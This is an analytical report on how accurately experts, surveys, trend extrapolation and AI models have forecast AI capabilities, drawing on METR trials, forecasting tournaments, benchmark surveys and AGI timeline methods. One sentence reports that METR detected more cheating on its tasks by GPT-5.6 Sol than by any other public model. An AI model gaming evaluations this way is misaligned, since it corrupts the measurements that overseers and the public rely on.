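Faulty tasks make scores near the top of the scale even harder to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that SWE-bench Verified has a ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI, which now rates the benchmark "Flawed", has estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors. A system that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score between 90 and 95%. Claude Opus 5's 97% is above that range, so either the estimate is too high or the model passes some of the faulty tasks, perhaps because their solutions were in its training data.

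## How well do experts judge present and future AI capabilities?

Experts have misjudged both present and future AI systems, and some of their forecasts went wrong because they started from a mistaken view of what AI could already do. People have often underestimated how well AI performs on benchmarks and overestimated how useful it is as a working tool.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

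Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured:

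effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed they had needed 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, a slowdown of 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

Outside experts made less accurate predictions than the developers. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted 61 minutes and the machine learning specialists 62.

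These were errors about the present. The tools already existed and the experts knew how the trial worked, so a wrong growth rate or a vague question explains little of the error. The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take correlated with the real times at about 0.6, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. But each job was done only once, with or without AI, so no developer could see how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

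The AI models may have been able to do the tasks even though using them slowed the developers down. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. An expert could therefore have judged the models' coding ability correctly and still been wrong about how much time they would save these developers.

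METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. It believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

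Asking people directly avoids this problem, but people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the original trial showed. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 as it would have been without AI. Looking back, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

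If respondents exaggerate by the same factor every year, they correctly reported growth by a factor of 1.54 in the past year, and forecast a factor of only 1.25 for the next. If they have become more enthusiastic, part of the reported growth comes from that enthusiasm, and we can't separate it from real growth using the survey alone.

### A capability that experts placed in the future

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters about biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and of how that risk would change if AI models gained certain abilities.

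In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The experts thought models would reach that level in the future, but test results suggested that existing models already had.

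The two risk figures show how much the mistake could matter. If p is the probability that models have the stated capabilities in 2028, then:

overall risk = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × risk without the capabilities

The last term can't be negative, so an overall risk of 0.3% requires p to be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. A person who gave exactly these answers, and who meant 0.3% as the overall risk, was treating the capabilities as unlikely even three years later. If models already had them, the same person's reasoning would put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. (The medians come from many people, so no single expert need have held both views.)

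The experts' error on the test was in judging how well AI already performed. Nobody can say whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer to the true risk of an epidemic. A model may also answer troubleshooting questions well without helping a beginner much in the lab, so an expert who was wrong about the test could still have been right to doubt that AI was useful in practice.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomized trial, run by an organisation called Active Site, of how access to AI models affects people's practical laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. AI had therefore probably helped less than they expected. They still thought such trials were informative,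 and predicted that the risk of an outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

### Rating present AI by committee

A more organised way to use experts is to define each level of ability before asking them where AI stands. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that compares countries' economic and social policies, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators for this purpose. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, object handling, and robotics.

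Each scale has five levels leading up to full human equivalence, and a short description of what AI systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. Thirty-two experts wrote the accompanying technical report and another 25 reviewed it. An expert group placed the best AI systems on each scale. The OECD explains each rating and describes what AI would have to do to reach the next level.

Experts have to say what they mean by a capability when its levels are written down. The developers in METR's trial never had to do this when they judged whether AI had helped them. Requiring consistent performance is also stricter than requiring success on half of all attempts, so an AI system can have a long 50% time horizon and still get a low rating.

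However, the ratings go out of date quickly. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 or any later model. By November 2026 they were two years old, long enough for the time horizon to double six times if it doubles every four months. Even if the experts rated the AI of 2024 perfectly, a forecaster who uses their table as today's starting level will be starting from the wrong place.

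The scales also don't make it easy to add a forecast change, because the levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. The step from level 2 to level 3 may take much longer than the step from 3 to 4. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that benchmark data are scarce in many areas, especially social reasoning and physical dexterity. Ratings in those areas depend more on the experts' judgement, with less to check it against. The OECD plans regular updates and formal surveys of experts, which would help with both problems.

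### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of long-range AI forecasts with known outcomes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

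Four of these were about what AI could do. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
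| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a probability of 25% should happen one time in four, so some of these forecasts aren't clearly bad on their own, but they look worse together. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in language models makes all of them more likely. If they were linked as strongly as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The combined result was therefore somewhere between rather surprising and very surprising given the experts' forecasts, and more surprising given the superforecasters'.

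Participants probably got the benchmarks wrong mostly because they misjudged the rate of change. They could look up the best published scores of 2022, but they had to guess how fast scores would rise. They had less information about the Olympiad. A participant who gave a low probability for 2025 may have underrated the mathematical ability of the 2022 models or expected it to improve slowly, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. The institute could have separated these errors by also asking participants how well existing models would do on Olympiad problems.

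The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts didn't come from a general habit of expecting little from new technology.

### Fifteen hard programming problems

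The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the institute asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

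GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that later scores could be lower because the benchmark's problems change over time. But the question is about the best score reached, so its answer can't now be below 33%.

Much of this error probably came from starting at too low a level. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the month the survey closed, so the best available model may have been at 33% before 2026 began. In that case, the experts' forecasts would have been too low even if AI had made no progress in 2026.

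The forecasters had little chance of knowing the models' current level accurately. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, and the four best models at the time of the question had each solved one, a score of 7%. One success in 15 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

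The same reader notes that the four earlier models hadn't all solved the same problem. Together they had solved three of the 15, or 20%, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI models had solved as a group. On that reading, the starting figure experts saw understated the combined ability of existing models, and the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how far AI advanced.

The wording adds a further complication because the best score on a small test rises partly through luck as developers release more models. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten such models each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. An expert who correctly predicted the typical ability of new models could therefore still have given too low an answer.

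### Separating a bad start from bad growth

The website AI Digest gave respondents to its survey starting values, which makes it easier to see which part of a forecast failed. The 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 where available.

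| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, but covered a much shorter period. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their answers hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Being wrong about what companies would publish could make a forecast too low even if the respondent was right about the models' abilities.

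The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and in this case the error in the starting figure can be separated from the error in growth. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, so the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36. The median forecast implies that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the figure given, but it grew 4.75 times from the corrected one, so the forecast growth was too low by a factor of 1.4. The two factors multiply to 1.9, so each error accounts for about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale.

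This split assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a year's growth. Anyone who noticed that the figure was out of date and allowed for 16 months of growth would have assumed a lower yearly rate, and more of their error would come from their growth estimate. Most of the written explanations were too vague to show which method respondents used.

On SWE-bench Verified, the errors partly offset each other. The survey's original starting score was 55%, and the organisers updated it several weeks later to include o3's 71.7%. Some respondents reasoned from the old figure, which should have made their forecasts too low, yet the median forecast of 88% was still seven points too high. It implied a gain of 16 points over o3's score, but the best system gained nine.

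The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models under an earlier version of its rules. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the median forecast for that category was 30%, but OpenAI raised that rating too. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasts of a company's ratings depend on the company's choices as well as on what its models can do.

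### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. In early 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category gives a lower grade, but the team prefers it because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and this method gives that subject less weight.

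It is also debatable how far the scenario was a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that details make any story less likely. Its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. A fair grader would therefore expect some details to be wrong but could still check whether the general pace was right.

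The causes of the shortfall differ by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario started from the correct score of about 72% but overestimated the rate of improvement. It predicted a gain of 13 points by mid-2025, and the best system gained only 2.5. Revenue did not fall short, since OpenAI's annualized figure of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Part of the apparent error in the time-horizon forecast came from a mistake in the published curve. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasting team originally published, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model the team had used in April 2025. Scoring only the published curve would therefore understate how well the forecasting method did over those months.

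The weakest grade was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, because the team's starting estimate was too high. METR's developer trial, which came out after the scenario was published, led the team to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its revised estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project says that uplift did grow significantly during the year and that the scenario was "arguably" graded too harshly.

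Suppose, for example, that the team thought uplift was 1.2 times and would reach 1.4 in a year, but it was really 1.05 and rose to 1.22. Uplift grew by about 16% instead of the predicted 17%, so the forecast of change was nearly perfect. But a grader who starts from the unrevised 1.2 sees a rise of 0.02 instead of 0.2, and reports progress at a tenth of the expected pace. A comment from the team at Second Thoughts confirms that its low uplift grade came from this kind of comparison, which used the old estimate for the start and a new one for the end.

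The size of the errors is less clear. METR's trial covered 16 developers who were not doing AI research. AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x, but the trial showed that developers can misjudge even whether AI helps or hinders them. AI Futures Project's estimates for the beginning and end of 2025, and its grade for the growth between them, are still partly guesses.

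### Experts compared with superforecasters

Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions of the 2022 tournament, on average giving the four actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters gave them. But the experts were less accurate on climate technology. They expected nearly twice as much carbon capture as the superforecasters. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

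Both results could arise because experts expect faster change in their own field than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts more accurate than outsiders' only when the field moves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, but when they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress. Four related AI outcomes are too few to tell whether the experts of 2022 understood AI better or were simply more inclined to expect change.

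The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. In the trial of laboratory skills, which involved existing AI models, superforecasters predicted the results better than the experts in biosecurity or virology did. Knowing a subject doesn't seem to guarantee a better estimate of what AI can currently do in it, perhaps because the question is as much about the AI models as about the laboratory work.

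Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. AI benchmark scores after 2022 fit neither description, and predicting no change would have been badly wrong for them.

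## How do the three kinds of forecast compare on the same question?

A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same quantity for the same date, made at about the same time and scored in the same way. Very few AI forecasts meet these conditions. The clearest case is the longest 80% time horizon that any model will reach by the end of 2026, because an expert panel has forecast it and anyone can extend METR's trend to the same date.

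### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel this question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the survey's baseline was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from members of the public.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings. There are 8.4 months between April 20 and the end of the year, so the median expert's answer implies one doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's original long-run figure. With a doubling time of 4 months, which is closer to recent estimates, the forecast is 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4), or 6.4 hours. METR calculates its doubling times from 50% horizons but says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

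Both forecasts start from 1.5 hours, so the whole difference between 3.4 and 6.4 hours comes from the assumed rate of growth.

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The published record had risen by 1.05 doublings in 18 days, almost nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year. But METR takes weeks to test a model and publish the result, so Anthropic had probably built this one before the survey began. If so, the shared starting level was about half the horizon of the best model that existed at the time.

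| Starting level | Doubling every 7.1 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours | 7.0 hours | 13.2 hours |

Correcting the starting value would roughly double either forecast, which is a slightly larger effect than switching between the two rates. However, 1.5 hours may still have been the right starting value for predicting METR's published record. If METR's results are as delayed in December as they were in April, the published record at the end of the year will also lag behind the best model.

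The record can't fall, so the outcome will be at least 3.1 hours, only 9% below the median expert's forecast. METR published new results on November 20, but Faisal reports only that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a working week, without stating the success rate. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon may be around 6 or 7 hours, since earlier models' 50% horizons were about 5.5 to 7 times their 80% horizons. That would favour the four-month forecast, but it is a rough inference from a second-hand figure.

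GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't provide a usable outcome either, because METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At the pace implied by the experts' answer for 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in February 2027.

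The experts' two answers therefore imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.23 doublings. If that takes until 2030, each doubling lasts between 29 and 39 months. Some experts may expect such a slowdown, but others may not have checked that their two answers were consistent. The median answers to the two questions may also come from different people.

### Other questions with more than one forecast

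We can compare benchmark-based forecasts with human judgement on three benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best scores for January 2026, and AI Digest's survey asked about the same benchmarks at the end of 2025. With some calculation, the table can also include the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026.

| Target | Extrapolation (7-month / 4-month doubling) | Benchmark-based | Expert or survey median | Outcome so far |
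|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 / 6.4 hours | | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 20 / 53 hours | 51 hours | 24 hours (Cotra alone) | at least 16 hours; perhaps 40 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |

The extrapolations for the 50% horizon start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The benchmark-based figure comes from Ho and colleagues, whose trend implies a capability score of about 3.4 at the end of 2026. Their formula converts that score to 51 hours. This is close to the 53 hours from the four-month doubling time, but the agreement is weak evidence because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons. The formula does not give 80% horizons, so that cell is empty.

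The outcome of about 40 hours would be closer to these two forecasts than to Cotra's 24 hours or the 20 hours from the slower trend. But it isn't final. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a model released in December could have about twice the horizon of one released in September.

Neither method was clearly better across the three benchmarks. The survey was almost exactly right on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was 0.40 too low. Pimpale and colleagues were slightly closer on Cybench (16 points too low instead of 20) and SWE-bench Verified (6 points too high instead of 7). Those last two differences are small and come from a single year, and the survey's respondents were not a panel of experts.

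When only one method has been used to forecast a question, the outcome can show that method's errors but not how it compares with the others. For example, *Think Fast* extrapolated the 50% horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reran the tasks on Astra and estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, around the level forecast for 2030. Because Astra nearly saturated the tasks, the plausible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

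### What forecasts of AGI disagree about

Long-range forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters can disagree about its date for three reasons, which a simple formula makes clear:

years until AGI = (level that counts as AGI − present level) / progress per year

The formula assumes steady progress on a single scale, which is unrealistic, but two people who agree on all three inputs must give the same date.

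The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

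The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes before 2100. Someone who held all the experts' median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts gave 2065 as the year when the conditional chance reaches 75%, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has questions about easier targets. On July 26, 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The four-year gap probably comes mostly from the different definitions, since many of the same people answered both questions with the same information about current systems. The 18-year gap between Metaculus's second date and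 the panel's conditional median is harder to explain because both the definitions and the forecasters differ. The forecasters may also disagree about how good AI is now or how fast it is improving.

Forecasts can also vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes another survey, of AI researchers in 2023. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question also depends on how soon employers adopt the technology, but that may not explain the whole 69-year gap. Even with a single definition, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

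Disagreement about the present level is often harder to notice, because people can draw different conclusions from the same benchmark scores. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot plan and have no internal model of how the world works. If AGI requires these, rising scores in coding and mathematics may not mean AI is much closer to it. Someone who thinks current systems already have a weaker form of general intelligence will see the same scores as steady progress toward AGI.

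Defining AGI as a score is one way to settle the first two inputs. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. At that rate, 30 points in 29 months, the score would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But the remaining points may be harder to gain, because they include long-term memory, where current systems have serious weaknesses. Forecasters who accept the test still have to estimate how quickly AI will gain those points.

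Asking the same people the same question again removes most of the problem of definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a scale of technological importance that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated the level AI would reach by 2040. The mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The answers don't show whether they raised their estimates of current AI or of its future progress.

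### What each method assumes

Sarma and colleagues review several ways of forecasting AGI. Their review is not systematic, and AI models wrote most of its first draft, although the human team checked the claims and references. It is most useful for setting out what each method assumes.

Survey forecasts depend on AI researchers being good at predicting when the technology will arrive, not just knowledgeable about it. This is hard to check because no one has a record of predicting AGI correctly. People who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to work in the field and answer surveys. One analysis, based on little data, found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked.

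Forecasting websites and prediction markets rely on individual errors cancelling out. They have done well on short-term questions with clear answers, but a market question about AGI ties up participants' money for years. Both also need precise rules for deciding when AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues think these rules favour narrower, easier targets, so the forecast dates are earlier than in surveys.

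Models based on computing power assume that enough of it, combined with better algorithms, will produce AGI. A 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median forecast of about 2050. The present level is easier to estimate in these models than in most others, because researchers can count chips and track spending. The amount needed for AGI is much less certain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades.

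Trend extrapolation assumes that progress will continue in the same pattern and that the measured quantity leads toward AGI. METR's time horizon could keep doubling even if AI remained poor at work that nobody can score automatically. Newsroom America quotes no AGI date but reports that reinforcement learning has improved AI's coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

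Forecasts by all these methods have moved earlier. Metaculus's median for AGI, for example, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues call the methods independent and say that their agreement strengthens the signal. This seems too strong. Survey respondents and Metaculus users read the same news and often the same METR charts, so a chart that overstates progress can shift several forecasts at once.

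### AI models as forecasters of AI

AI models can also make forecasts, including about AI progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. In the test, called CUSP, the models had to predict whether an advance would happen, by what method and when. The researchers scored the models mainly on events after their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end.

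When choosing from four options, the models were fairly good at picking the method that later worked. GPT-5.4 got 79% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, all six models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4.

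Searching for information from before its cutoff helped GPT-5.4 only a little in predicting the dates of later events. Wu and colleagues scored each date the model gave as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a perfect answer scores 1 and one seven months off scores about 0.5. On a sample of events after the cutoff, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.24 without search and 0.31 with a web search limited to information from before the cutoff. With unrestricted search it averaged 0.75, because it could find reports of the events themselves.

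Wu and colleagues also asked the models to forecast AI benchmark results that did not exist yet, and gave them the record as of April 2026, which removed most of the uncertainty about the starting level. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, the record was 79.6%, and the question was when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May 2026, earlier than any of the six models had predicted.

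On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the record without tools was 56.8% in April. The models predicted that it would reach between 59% and 68% by October, a gain of 2 to 11 points in six months. The record had risen by about 20 points in the previous five months, from the 37% that Sarma and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro. Wu and colleagues did not score these forecasts, but some are inconsistent. For example, GPT-OSS predicted that the record with tools would be 75% in October 2026 and 73% six months later, but a record cannot fall.

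Wu and colleagues compared people with one model, GPT-4o, and people did better. Given the same background information about 100 AI-related advances, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. People's date score was 0.65 and GPT-4o's was 0.54. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The advances had already happened, and some participants may have recognised them despite instructions to skip any they knew.

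Comparisons with people also depend on whether each side's forecast is a single forecast or a combination of several. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which covers a benchmark of general world events, objects that it compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so part of any human lead may come from combining forecasts. A fairer test would combine several AI forecasts too.

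### Combining methods

Combining forecasts from many people works well on questions with clear answers, but evidence that combining different methods improves forecasts of AI is scarce. The benefit depends on how closely their errors are related. If two unbiased forecasts each have a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of r:

standard error of the average = s√((1 + r)/2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the standard error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8. Errors in AI forecasts are probably strongly correlated, because the same unexpected advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can make all the forecasts too low.

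In each of the three benchmark comparisons for the end of 2025, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction, so their average could not beat the better one. On Cybench, the average of 66% and 62% is 64%, which is 18 points below the outcome. On RE-Bench, the average is 0.92, much worse than the survey's 1.1. If a forecaster didn't know in advance which method to trust, averaging would still have protected them from the full error of the worse one.

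Averaging the forecasts gives less protection against a shared mistake about the present. For the 80% horizon at the end of 2026, the geometric mean of 3.4 and 6.4 hours is 4.7 hours. Both forecasts start from 1.5 hours, so if that starting value is wrong, all three figures are wrong by the same factor, and adding more forecasts that start from it would not help.

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers not to treat AGI forecasts as independent data points to average. They recommend examining the assumptions behind each forecast and testing plans against several possible futures. This is sensible when forecasts rest on incompatible views. Averaging forecasts of 2030 and 2060 gives 2045, which perhaps neither forecaster considers likely. A planner can instead give each view a probability and keep both dates. Choosing those probabilities still takes judgement, and there are too few resolved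 forecasts to base them on past accuracy.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individuals did no better than simple extrapolation, but most of the questions were not about AI capability. A better test would be to publish a trend forecast and a benchmark-based forecast when each expert survey opens, and to ask the experts how capable they think the best existing system is, including systems that nobody has measured yet. In the April survey, the answers would have shown how many respondents thought the 1.5-hour baseline was already out of date.
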